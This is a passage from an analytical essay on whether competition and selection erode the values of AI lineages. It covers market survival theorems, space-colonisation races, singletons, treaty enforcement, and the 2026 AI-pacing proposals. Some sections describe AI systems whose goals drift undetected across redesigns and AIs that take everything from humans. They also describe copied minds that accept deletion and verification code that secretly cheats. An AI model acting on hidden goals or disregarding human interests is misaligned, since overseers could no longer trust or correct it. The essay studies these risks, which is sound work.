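Faster growth shortens the years in the table but doesn't change the last column. If a lineage diverts 1% of its growth, its odds halve each time its rival doubles 100 times, and physical limits may prevent the rival from doubling that often. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much, which is 44 doublings more. If two lineages started equal and the rival doubled 44 times, a lineage that diverted 1% would still have 42% of their combined resources, and one that diverted 10% would have less than 5%.

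Values that call for a set amount of something are much easier to keep under competition than values that call for a share of everything, because using a fixed amount of resources holds a lineage back much less than using a fixed percentage. For example, if a lineage with 100 units of resources grows at 30% a year and uses one unit every year to keep a certain number of people comfortable, it ends up about 3.3% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the percentage gap never grows beyond that.

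If a lineage can wait until competition ends to use resources on its values, it loses nothing it values by waiting and will have far more resources to use. But some values have to be acted on during the competition. Money saved for later doesn't help someone who is ill today, and a company that lies now and plans to be honest later has already broken its rule against lying.

### Spreading first and spending later

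Agents seem to lose the least by waiting to act on their values when the competition is to settle space. Suppose two neighbouring civilisations send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. One civilisation wants to fill the places it reaches with people who enjoy their lives, while the other only wants to reach more places. The first can expand just as aggressively as the second and start creating those people after its probes have settled the last places within reach. Until then, its probes only have to carry the extra instruction to do so.

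That instruction adds very little to what a probe must carry. A probe already needs software, star maps and a large library of engineering knowledge, so a few more directives might add a billionth to its data and slow it down by a trillionth. Over a journey of ten billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which light covers in under four days. These figures are guesses, but the slowdown could be much larger and still matter little. Even a slowdown of one in a million would put the probe only 10,000 light-years behind, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy.

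The argument assumes that the territory is limited. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are moving away too fast for anyone to reach, so the race to settle new territory must eventually end. In an endless universe, even a disadvantage of a trillionth would eventually be too much, since the faster probes would surround the slower ones. The argument also assumes that settlers can hold what they have reached. If attackers could easily take it, the settlers would have to keep using nearly all their resources for defence.

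Competition in a market has no set end. At a continuous growth rate of 30% a year, a lineage that waits another year has about 35% more to spend, and the same is true the year after. A lineage that always finds it worthwhile to wait never spends anything. Observers could not distinguish it from a lineage with power-maximising values, which treat growth and control of resources as ends in themselves. To prevent this, its designers would have to fix in advance the conditions under which it stops competing, and rivals who knew those conditions could prepare for them.

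### Patience and accurate beliefs in markets

Economists have proved a result about investors that is close to the survival argument. Blume and Easley found in 1992 that investors with accurate forecasts can lose out to those with worse ones when all of them save at the same rate. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let investors choose how much to save. Among equally patient investors, the accurate forecasters then drove the others out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, generalised this result and proved that, in an efficient market, only patience and beliefs determine who survives.

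*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) works through a simple version. In each period the world is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability, and traders share a limited supply of a single good. Markets are complete, which means that for every state there is a security that pays out only if that state occurs. Traders differ in three ways:

- their beliefs about how likely each state is
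- their discount factor β, the weight they give to consumption in the next period relative to this one
- their payoff function, which specifies how much they benefit from each amount they consume.

A trader's survival index is ln β minus the KL divergence between the trader's beliefs and the true probabilities. This divergence, which also gave growth regret in Lo and Zhao's model, is zero for accurate beliefs and rises with error. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market ends up consuming almost nothing. In the table, the first of two states has a true probability of 60%.

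| Trader | Discount factor | Believed probability | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and accurate | 0.99 | 60% | −0.010 |
| Patient, slightly wrong | 0.99 | 50% | −0.030 |
| Impatient and accurate | 0.96 | 60% | −0.041 |
| Patient, badly wrong | 0.99 | 40% | −0.091 |

Only the first trader survives. If that trader left, the second would take over the market because its patience outweighs its error. Prices would then reflect its mistaken belief indefinitely, even though a trader with accurate beliefs had once been in the market.

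Because supply is limited, the traders' payoff functions affect how quickly the loser's consumption shrinks but not who loses. Trade links the traders' marginal utilities, which are the benefits each would get from a little more of the good. If two traders have different indexes, the ratio of the loser's marginal utility to the winner's grows without limit. The winner's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because the winner can't consume more than the total supply, so the loser's must rise without limit. That happens only if the loser's consumption shrinks to nothing.

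When payoffs are logarithmic and traders are equally patient, wealth moves between them according to Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. If one of two equally rich traders gives a state a 60% chance, the other gives it 40%, and the state occurs, they end up with 60% and 40% of the wealth. Selection in this market is therefore a form of learning, limited by what the best-informed trader knows.

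The theorem implies that agents can keep some values and still compete. Two traders who are equally patient and have accurate beliefs both survive, whether they buy hospitals or monuments. But values that require spending now amount to a lower discount factor. With logarithmic payoffs, a trader with a discount factor of 0.99 spends 1% of its wealth each period, and one with 0.96 spends 4%. If both have accurate beliefs, the second trader's wealth relative to the first's halves about every 23 periods. The theorem assumes that every trader discounts the future at least a little. A trader with power-maximising values, who never wants to spend at all, would act as if it were more patient than any trader in the model.

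*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists three circumstances in which markets may fail to select for correct beliefs: markets are incomplete, consumption grows too quickly, or beliefs and discount factors are correlated. The second trader in the table shows what can go wrong when the patient traders hold the mistaken beliefs.

Blume and Easley explain that traders with good judgement can lose out when markets are incomplete. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset push up its price. Those with accurate beliefs see that saving now offers a poor return, so they sensibly consume more and save less, and as a result they disappear from the market. An AI lineage that correctly judged data centres to be overpriced might likewise invest less and be displaced by rivals that overpaid.

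Fast growth undermines the proof. If the supply of goods has no limit, the winner's marginal utility can fall towards zero, so the loser's consumption need not vanish, and attitudes to risk can matter again. This makes the theorem harder to apply to AI, because an economy with advanced AI might grow at 30% a year or more.

Spending on values can also ruin a firm that has no better rival. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners want the most valuable stream of dividends. The best policy for these owners caps the earnings the firm retains, and a long enough run of losses will bankrupt any firm with such a cap. If half of all years are bad and a firm's reserves can cover four bad years in a row but not five, the chance that it fails within 200 years is at least 72%. If the dividends go to charity, the charity loses that income when the firm fails.

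The theorem's most important limitation is that it covers only peaceful trade. Agents in the model cannot steal, deceive customers, threaten rivals or design successors, so the theorem does not test the most doubtful premises of the survival argument.

### Whether goals survive redesign

Copying errors are the easiest threat to deal with. Suppose a system keeps three copies of its goals and regularly compares them, correcting any bit on which one copy disagrees with the other two. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, a given bit will be wrong in two copies about three times in a trillion. With five copies, it would have to be wrong in three, which happens about once in 10¹⁷. As an illustration, the commenter on *Intelligence or Evolution?* who dismissed mutation among superintelligences supposed that preventing every future error would take 0.001% of a system's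 resources. If keeping its values slowed a lineage's growth by that fraction, its size relative to a rival would halve only after the rival had doubled 100,000 times.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue more broadly that advanced AI would let an institution store even complicated values digitally, keep them accurate with error correction, and spread copies widely enough to survive local disasters. The institution could then remain stable until a worldwide catastrophe or an intelligent agent disrupted it. Human institutions have never had this option, because their founders die and later members reinterpret what the founders wrote.

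However, keeping a record of a goal is easier than making a successor pursue it. Suppose a lineage stores the instruction "serve the user's interests" without error for a century. A successor with a new architecture and a much richer picture of the world still has to work out what counts as an interest, and may reach a different answer from its predecessor. In current AI models, any goals they may have are spread through the same weights as everything else they have learned, so developers can't hold the goals fixed while changing the rest.

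Waiting makes the problem worse, because selection can't remove successors that have lost the original goal if they behave just like those that kept it for as long as competition lasts. The goal can then slowly degrade, like a gene that accumulates mutations once it no longer affects survival. Training could also shift the goal in a particular direction. If developers reward a system year after year for gaining resources that it wants only as a means, it might come to want them for their own sake. Its behaviour wouldn't reveal the change until it was time to spend the resources.

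The lineage therefore has to check its successors itself, and checking takes time. Suppose each release multiplies a lineage's resources by 1.5. One lineage releases a successor every ten months, while another takes an eleventh month to make sure that the successor has kept the lineage's goals. The careful lineage's odds halve about every sixteen years.

An agent that cares only about how many descendants share its goals may do better without checking that its successors keep them. Suppose that without the extra month for the check, 2% of successors lose the goals at each release. Those that keep them still multiply by 1.47 every ten months, which is faster growth than 1.5 every eleven months with the check. In this example, the check increases the number of descendants with the original goals only if it prevents losses of more than about 3.6% per release. But without the check, fewer than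 half of the successors have the original goals after 35 releases, or 29 years.

So selection may favour successors that resemble their designers closely but not perfectly. The best degree of resemblance depends on how fast designs are improving. When a new architecture could bring large gains but nobody fully understands it, a lineage that adopts only designs it is certain will keep its goals falls far behind. Once improvements become small, it can be strict without losing much, and locked copies like those in Harris's model would give up very little. The example also assumes that successors lose their goals independently. If a lineage runs a million copies of a single design, they will all keep the goals or all lose them, so skipping the check is much riskier.

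### Whether every strategy can be copied

Even with perfect successors, an agent may be unable or unwilling to do what its rivals do. A rival with power-maximising values is the hardest to copy. A patient lineage wants resources for some later use, so at some point it has to set some aside for that use, which a power-maximiser never has to do.

Suppose the two lineages each hold half a unit of resources and compete for one new unit, and each wins a share of it in proportion to what it spends. The power-maximiser spends everything. To finish with as much as possible, the patient lineage should spend about 0.21 units. It then wins 29% of the new unit, whereas it would have won half against a rival that also wanted to keep something. It finishes with 0.59 units, and the power-maximiser finishes with 0.71.

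The patient lineage does fairly well in that first contest, ending with 45% of everything left. But if the two keep competing for further units and the patient lineage looks only one contest ahead, its holdings level off at about 0.62, while the power-maximiser wins nearly all of each new unit and uses it up to win the next. A bargain to stop the waste could help two patient lineages, but it would give nothing to a rival that values the expansion itself.

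Such rivals may take only a modest share. Whoever reaches a distant resource first may be able to defend it easily, because an attacker has to bring weapons a long way. If there were an 80% chance that defence has this advantage, and power-maximisers took everything otherwise, they would take about 20% on average. Using more energy to travel faster may also gain them little. A probe at 99.9% of the speed of light needs 3.5 times as much energy as one at 99%, and arrives less than 1% sooner. But a rival could use that energy to send more probes, and nobody knows whether defence is easier than attack. Holding a position in a market is harder, because customers can leave at any time.

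Moral constraints are a more familiar difficulty. Like the law-abiding agent in Hendrycks's story, an agent that won't lie, steal or cause suffering has fewer options than its rivals. How much this disadvantages it depends on how courts and customers respond to such acts. The agent can't avoid the problem by competing now and acting on its values later, because it objects to the acts themselves.

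An agent may also have dependants to protect. If its values include the welfare of biological humans, it has to keep them fed and safe, and they can survive only in a far narrower range of conditions than machines can. This could take few resources, as with the fixed budget above. The greater danger is that a rival can threaten these humans, while the agent has nothing comparable to threaten in return.

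The original proof applies only when one side's gain is the other's loss, and threats show why this limit matters. Suppose two equally strong parties can fight for control, with a 35% chance of victory for each and a 30% chance of ruin for both. One party cares about the world as a whole. It values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and ruin at 0, so fighting is worth 1.75 to it and giving way is worth 2. The other party values only its own victory, so it will fight unless its opponent gives way. The first party therefore gives way. It has the same weapons and could have made the same threat, but it would not have wanted to carry it out.

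Less cautious agents also have an advantage, at least until one of their risks turns out badly. They don't stop to consider whether a strategy conflicts with their own values, and they can act before a more reflective rival has finished thinking. Open-mindedness can be a disadvantage even in the economists' peaceful markets. Blume and Easley found that, among traders who learn from evidence by the standard rules of probability and whose initial hypotheses include the truth, the market favors those who start with a narrower range of hypotheses, because they have less to learn. A trader whose hypotheses exclude the truth doesn't get this advantage.

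Some goals are also easier to pass on than others. Developers can train an AI more reliably to maximise something they can measure, such as clicks or revenue, than to improve people's lives. Simple goals may be easier for a group to agree on, and some values are easier to argue for than others, whatever their merits.

None of this proves that good values lose. It's easy to imagine a rival whose values give it some advantage over one's own, but that refutes only the extremely strong claim that no possible values could. The outcome depends on which rivals actually appear. Many agents with bad values will have constraints and dependants of their own, and an agent that others trust can make agreements that a known cheat can't.

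### Patience as a substitute for adaptive values

An agent may compete because it has adaptive values, such as a love of growth or hard work, or because it values something else but is patient and expects to need the resources. Selection responds to the behaviour, so either reason is enough and a little of one can make up for a lack of the other, while agents with neither lose out.

This suggests that selection on values would be strongest early on. The first AI systems to act on their own may be short-sighted and inconsistent, much as people are. Among such agents, those who enjoy competing compete harder, so their values spread. Once every surviving agent plans far ahead, differences in values have less effect on behaviour. Suppose a concern for people lowers a lineage's odds by 5% per generation until its members become patient, and has no effect afterwards. Lineages with this concern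 that started as half the population would shrink to 26% of it if patience took 20 generations to develop, and to 0.6% if it took 100.

Selection also favours patience itself, as the survival index implies, so it will spread whatever other values the first patient agents happen to hold. If the first AIs to plan decades ahead come from a single developer, that developer's choices could become common for reasons unrelated to their merits.

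Whether competition eventually stops shaping agents' values depends mostly on their successors. Competition would have no further effect on values if one system outgrew all the others while keeping its goals intact, or if many systems learned to build successors that shared their values perfectly. The mixture of values at that point would then shape everything afterwards. This would be good if people had aligned the systems by then, but disastrous if the dominant goals were arbitrary or harmful.

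If building faithful successors continues to take extra time, agents' values will continue to affect how well they compete. Plans in which aligned AIs first compete without restraint and only later serve people would then be unreliable, since those AIs would have to keep one purpose through a long series of drastic redesigns while rivals less concerned with preserving their values advanced faster. But a fanatical system with a pointless fixed goal would face the same disadvantage.

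Competition doesn't have to erase the values agents start with. Agents mostly have to adapt to other agents, so there may be many stable outcomes, and which one occurs can depend on who was there first. Land vertebrates still have a body plan based on four limbs, inherited from fish, after hundreds of millions of years of fierce competition. Early choices about AI values might also last, because later designs build on them, though nobody could predict which ones would.

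## Whether foresight hastens the loss of values or lets agents prevent it

Suppose the managers of a company that sells a candid model forecast that flattering models will take over the market. They can keep the model candid and accept a shrinking share, drop candour now before they lose more customers, or try to change the terms of competition, for instance by agreeing with their rivals that nobody will sell flattering models. Foresight can therefore help protect a value or speed its loss, depending on how the managers respond.

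### Keeping values and shrinking

A company can lose market share while it grows. If the candid company grows by 5% a year in a market that grows by 30%, it will be 1.6 times its original size after ten years, but its share will have fallen from 10% to 1.2%. Its owners will have succeeded if they wanted to serve a certain number of people honestly, but failed if they wanted most people to get honest answers.

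In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Robin Hanson accepts that people may choose this path, but warns that tendencies like theirs will then make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. If people build a useful bridge at the expense of their lineage's growth, fewer people like them will be around to build the next one. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer later. Suppose a generous lineage builds 100 bridges in its first generation but halves in size every generation. It will never build more than 200. A lineage that builds 50 per generation and stays the same size will have overtaken it after four generations.

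A minority also has to be safe from its stronger neighbours. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. On the continents, farmers took the foragers' land, but for a long time nobody could reach the most isolated islands. Agents with foresight could look for such a refuge before they need one. Markets have few of them, although a company that owns its computers and has loyal customers may come close to having one.

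### Dropping values early

Suppose one of a hundred companies with equal market shares releases a flattering model, and the ratio of its share to the combined share of its candid rivals rises by 10% a quarter. Selection alone would take about twelve years to bring the model to half the market. If the other 99 companies foresee this and switch at their next release, candour disappears within months without any company having to fail. The companies could switch even before a flattering model existed, if they were convinced that one would win.

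Predictions can also destroy values that selection would have left alone. Suppose a company's profit depends on what most of its rivals sell:

| | Most rivals are candid | Most rivals flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays candid | 10 | 4 |
| Company flatters | 8 | 6 |

If every company is candid, a single company that switches to flattery earns less than the rest, so selection keeps flattery out. But a company that thinks its rivals are more likely than not to switch does better by switching too. A forecast that candour will disappear would therefore come true if enough companies believed it. Companies might also abandon candour for a design that turns out not to be the best competitor, like the misdirected lineages in Lo and Zhao's model.

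Only some agents have a reason to abandon a value early. Owners who care about candour for its own sake gain nothing from a large company that has permanently given it up. They might flatter for a while and plan to return to candour, but they wouldn't choose a successor that no longer wanted to return to it, whereas owners who care more about the company's survival would. Early abandonment is therefore most likely where the people who choose the successor, such as investors or managers with shares, never held the value very strongly.

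### Whether the winners want to reproduce

More generally, Hanson expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will directly and consciously value having more descendants. Natural selection has always favoured creatures that have many descendants, but it has worked through a jumble of habits and desires that those creatures poorly understand. A liking for sweet food, for instance, helps only where sweet food is scarce and nourishing. A creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out what that required in each new situation.

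The prediction covers artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and communities that reproduce as a unit as well as individuals. It also covers societies with strict rules, where pleasing or influencing those in power is a means to having descendants. Selection favours those who please the mob if mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, and those who gain influence over a world government if it decides who may reproduce.

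Hanson expects this to happen through selection, but designers who believed the argument could build such an agent in one step. Investors looking for the AI system with the best long-term prospects might ask for one.

However, an owner need not adopt the values of a winning design. It can use the design's methods and keep its original goal, as firms can when they copy a rival's production methods. An agent that wants to build hospitals can also reason explicitly about how to gain the most resources in each new situation, which gives it the flexibility that Hanson attributes to agents that value reproduction. The two kinds of agent may behave identically in the environments where selection acts. Hanson's argument therefore gives good reason to expect that successful agents will consciously pursue growth, but less reason to expect that they will want nothing else.

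The difference between the two disappears if successors come to value the means for their own sake, either because training has kept rewarding them for growth or because they are copies of a rival's AI that already did. An owner who copies a rival's AI manager runs both risks, while one who copies a pricing formula runs neither.

Hanson could reply that an agent that ever stops to build hospitals will lose ground to one that doesn't. This holds only while the competition continues, so the prediction is most convincing if the competition never ends. Hanson also added to the essay that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them the behaviour that maximises reproduction might also serve other values. The conditions that sustain such an outcome could be hard to maintain over long periods, and the outcome itself might drift.

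### Races that every side would rather avoid

Agents that keep their values can still waste the resources they meant to use to pursue them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who spread through space from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. A colony grows on the resources of its oasis and then launches probes, called seeds, to start new colonies. No one can enforce property rights in unsettled oases, so the first seed to reach one keeps it.

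The settlers in the model plan ahead. They choose how long to stay, how fast and how far to send their seeds, and how sturdy to make them, and they take account of what they expect other colonies to do. But selection determines who is at the front. Let x be the distance between a colony and its successor, T the time from one landing to the next, and G the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey. The settlers at the leading edge are those whose strategy gives

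the largest possible x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

To see why, suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so that G is 2. Another lineage launches as many seeds but makes them faster, and only one in 1,000 survives. Its G is 1, so it only just replaces itself, but its speed puts it ahead and it becomes the new front. Faster lineages keep taking over the front in this way until each colony there has only one surviving seed on average.

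Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes whatever burns easily and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind try to catch up, rather than settling down to build lasting civilisations, if they have kept their ancestors' preferences. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), life at the frontier allows few luxuries, though Hanson thinks the colonists could still find value and happiness in it.

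This weakens the argument that settlers could spread first and act on their values later, which works only if the race leaves enough resources behind. Hanson assumes that few quickly usable resources would remain, because a colony can't easily reuse what it spends on growing and launching seeds. How much would remain is unknown, and large stores of resources that are slow to use might be worth a great deal to a patient civilisation.

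Foresight alone doesn't prevent such a race. Suppose two civilisations compete for 100 stars. Going slowly uses up 20% of the resources at each star, and racing uses up 50%. If both choose the same speed, each gets half the stars. If only one races, it gets 90. The table shows what one civilisation has left.

| | The other goes slowly | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slowly | 40 | 8 |
| It races | 45 | 25 |

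Both civilisations would rather have 40 than 25, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better forecasts don't help here, since they make each civilisation more confident that the other will race.

A binding agreement changes the payoffs. Suppose each side first deposits some resources with a third party and loses them if it races. Going slowly is then worthwhile if the other side does the same and the deposit is more than 5 units, or whatever the other side does if the deposit is more than 17. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues to secure environmental treaties this way, and suggests that peace treaties could do the same.

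Most agreements between states have no such security. In one of Assadi's examples, two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by letting the first country have 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. The second country might therefore prefer to fight now.

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement without further orders from either side. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the design. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote code that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country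 could have claimed credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this because an AI built on a large neural network may understand its own workings little better than people understand their own brains.

Small groups often manage without any of this. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along by one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves, which was practical because they were few and fished side by side.

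Settlers in space would be much harder to police. Hanson's 2008 essay places the crucial period for coordination just after competitive colonisation becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, people there can send later, better ships after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows and technology stops improving, nobody can catch up with colonists who left at close to the fastest possible speed. Foresight is most valuable in the early period, because a later agreement couldn't be enforced on those colonists.

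### A single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that only a singleton could reliably control evolution. Competition could favour agents without happiness, humour or even conscious experience if those things did not help them compete. A singleton could prevent this by changing what succeeds, for example by taxing lineages that put everything into growth and subsidising those that spend some of their resources on a good life.

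*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

The authority has to cover everyone because a small exception can grow. Suppose a government makes 99% of the economy spend on welfare, which lowers that part's continuous growth rate from 30% a year to 27%. The other 1% is outside the government's control and still grows at 30%. After about 153 years, the exempt part is as large as the rest. A government that foresaw this would have a strong reason to extend its rule, by force if necessary.

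Shulman describes how copied minds could make a singleton easier to build. Shulman's superorganism is a group of copies that will accept deletion for their shared aims. The group could save one well-tested mind when its loyalties were clear, and run billions of copies of it as police, soldiers and officials. After a short time at work, a fresh copy would replace each one before experience could change its values. Because nobody redesigns the mind, this avoids the problem of passing goals to a redesigned successor.

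Copies could also enforce treaties between governments that don't trust each other. Shulman imagines teams of inspectors with members from every government in a coalition, each able to raise the alarm independently. All messages are short and public, so inspectors can't easily send secrets home. The teams also regularly return to a saved state, which erases what they have learned. A government could then let foreign inspectors examine everything it does. If enough governments joined, the coalition would amount to a singleton.

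The same readiness for sacrifice could make war more likely. Suppose one side can destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That threat would deter ordinary individuals, who would each face a 90% chance of death, but it might not deter a superorganism, which could regard the deaths as a temporary loss of hardware. The superorganism would need to double only 3.3 times to recover, which would take about ten weeks if its economy doubled every three weeks.

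A superorganism would also have already gone through competition. Shulman warns that, before any singleton formed, selection could give emulated minds values that humanity would regard as a loss. Shulman proposes choosing and training the earliest emulations carefully, so that whatever they later build starts from better values.

A singleton is only one of Assadi's three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gives a world government an 80% chance, coordination an 80% chance if there is no such government, and strong defence an 80% chance if there is neither must accept at least a 0.8% chance of an evolutionary future. If each chance is 50%, the minimum is 12.5%. The probability could be higher, because a world government might still allow competition to continue.

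### Stagnation, tyranny and permanent errors

Hanson agrees that the only way to escape the pressure on values is to stop or nearly stop evolution, but he thinks this would do too much harm. A civilisation that held its values fixed in a changing universe would risk rotting from within, as old legal systems and software tend to. It would have less influence than it might have had, and would be safe only until it met aliens who had kept evolving. The summary of a later interview, Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, reports Hanson's view that humanity is already losing its ability to adapt, and that a more adaptive successor is likely to replace the present world order.

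Tyranny is a more immediate danger. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why a worldwide totalitarian state could last. Its citizens would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate economically and scientifically without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, since "Avoid all change" is an easy rule for rulers to follow. Competition between states has so far punished governments that ruin their countries, and a singleton would remove that check. Shulman's loyal copies would remove another, because a government that used them as police could never lose their support.

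These drawbacks are hard to separate from the benefits. A world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have governed for only a tiny part of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable. A singleton must be extremely durable to protect values from evolution permanently, and any mistake in those values would last just as long. For example, founders who saw nothing wrong with slavery and made it permanent would have been using their foresight in exactly the way Bostrom's argument supports.

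A narrower authority would reduce this danger. It could forbid a few practices, such as building AIs that copy themselves without permission, and leave people free to compete and change their minds about everything else. Assadi suggests that multilateral coordination may be more promising than a world government. But Assadi also points out that if competition usually defeats deliberate choice, any deliberate plan to stop competition will probably fail too.

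### Whether competition can produce good values

These arguments assume that values worth keeping need protection from competition. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge questions this. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has displaced all the others. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a kind's fitness depends on how common it is. The more common one kind becomes, the more its rivals gain by specialising against it.

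Millidge concedes that plankton don't have values, but human values also came out of competition. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger at cheats helps keep cooperation going. Other mammals seem to have similar drives, which suggests that these values are not an accident of human history. Millidge thinks that competing AIs might develop similar values, and perhaps also social arrangements like liberalism, which let people who disagree work together.

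Millidge also doubts that relief from competition protects values. When a population has slack, meaning resources it doesn't need for survival, its traits tend to drift at random, and random changes seldom lead to anything its members would have wanted. If Millidge is right, a singleton would have to do more than shelter its citizens from competition to protect their values.

Cooperation evolves only when agents have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and a way to communicate. They also need to meet again and remember what happened. Suppose the two civilisations in the race for 100 stars expect further contests of the same kind, and each would respond to a broken promise by racing in every later one. Going slowly is then the better choice as long as the chance of another contest is above one in four. At the edge of Hanson's colonisation wave there may be no second contest,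 because those who lose the first are too far behind to compete.

Millidge names several ways AIs might fail to meet these conditions. One AI might become more powerful than all the others combined. AIs with a single fixed goal might have little to trade. AIs might merge instead of cooperating, or read each other's minds so reliably that they didn't need honesty as a value. They might also be able to calculate in each case whether cheating would benefit them. Humans can't, which is one reason they follow general rules such as not stealing.

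A more serious objection is that cooperation among AIs may not include people. Early farmers cooperated with one another while driving foragers off the land. If humans had nothing to offer and no means of retaliating, AIs could be kind and fair among themselves and still take everything. The human example is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people judge the results of competition by values that competition gave them, and so were likely to approve. Millidge's argument gives reason to doubt that competition leaves nothing of value, but it doesn't show that anyone today would choose what remains.

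### The 2026 calls to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for limits on the race between those companies. Nolan (2026) reported on it a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures within a week. The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. Willison says they are concerned about intense competition combined with faster progress as AI automates AI research.

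The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asks for ways to coordinate later, not a slowdown now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in the same terms as the race for stars: each might prefer that all slow down, but none wants to slow down alone.

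Amodei made a more specific proposal in September. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, it had three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some international coordination that includes China. Amodei preferred regulation to voluntary promises because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). Bostrom gave the same reason for a singleton, but Amodei applied it to one industry.

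In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists among them risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and government power to block a model's training as well as its release. Amodei also wants to limit how quickly AI systems can improve AI systems, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

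A lineage that waits voluntarily to check whether its successors have kept its goals could fall behind its rivals, which would put its values at risk. If every rival has to wait too, the lineage can make that check without falling behind. In a post that Hot Air quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

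David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, had answered the September proposal with "go ahead" in a post quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow it down without anyone's permission. He added that they already have good commercial reasons to do so, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous claims. Demanding regulation and relief from antitrust law as well looked to him like an attempt to form a cartel.

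If Sacks is right about the incentives, the two companies aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, and each should slow down whatever the other does. Anthropic's six-week delay fits that view, but it also fits the view that a company can tolerate one short delay but not a long series of them. How long the two can delay depends on how far behind their competitors are. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead and a 90-day wait about three quarters, so the two companies can't slow down for long unless their followers do too.

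Two competitors that agree on how fast to develop their products may be breaking antitrust law, which is why Amodei wanted the government to mediate or at least allow the discussions. Sacks's advice avoids this legal risk only if each company slows down without relying on a promise from the other.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulators, identifies a problem that would remain even if the companies had good intentions. Audits cost about the same for a large company as for a small one. If an audit cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The rules would then select for size, whether or not they also selected for safety. Sacks also complained that METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei had named, has close ties to Anthropic's investors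 and staff. This is a small-scale version of Hanson's point that agents would compete to control a world government because it sets the terms of competition.

Others think the proposals ask for too little. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They wrote that this kind of coordination is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of racing to the front to show its rivals how to behave responsibly. The strategy may spread good practices, but it also pushes those rivals to race.

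The parties hardest to bind to an agreement are outside the industry. Alberto reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the September proposal, while Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development. Sacks thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. A pact that covered only American companies would be like the government that controls 99% of the economy, but with a much larger exempt share from the start.
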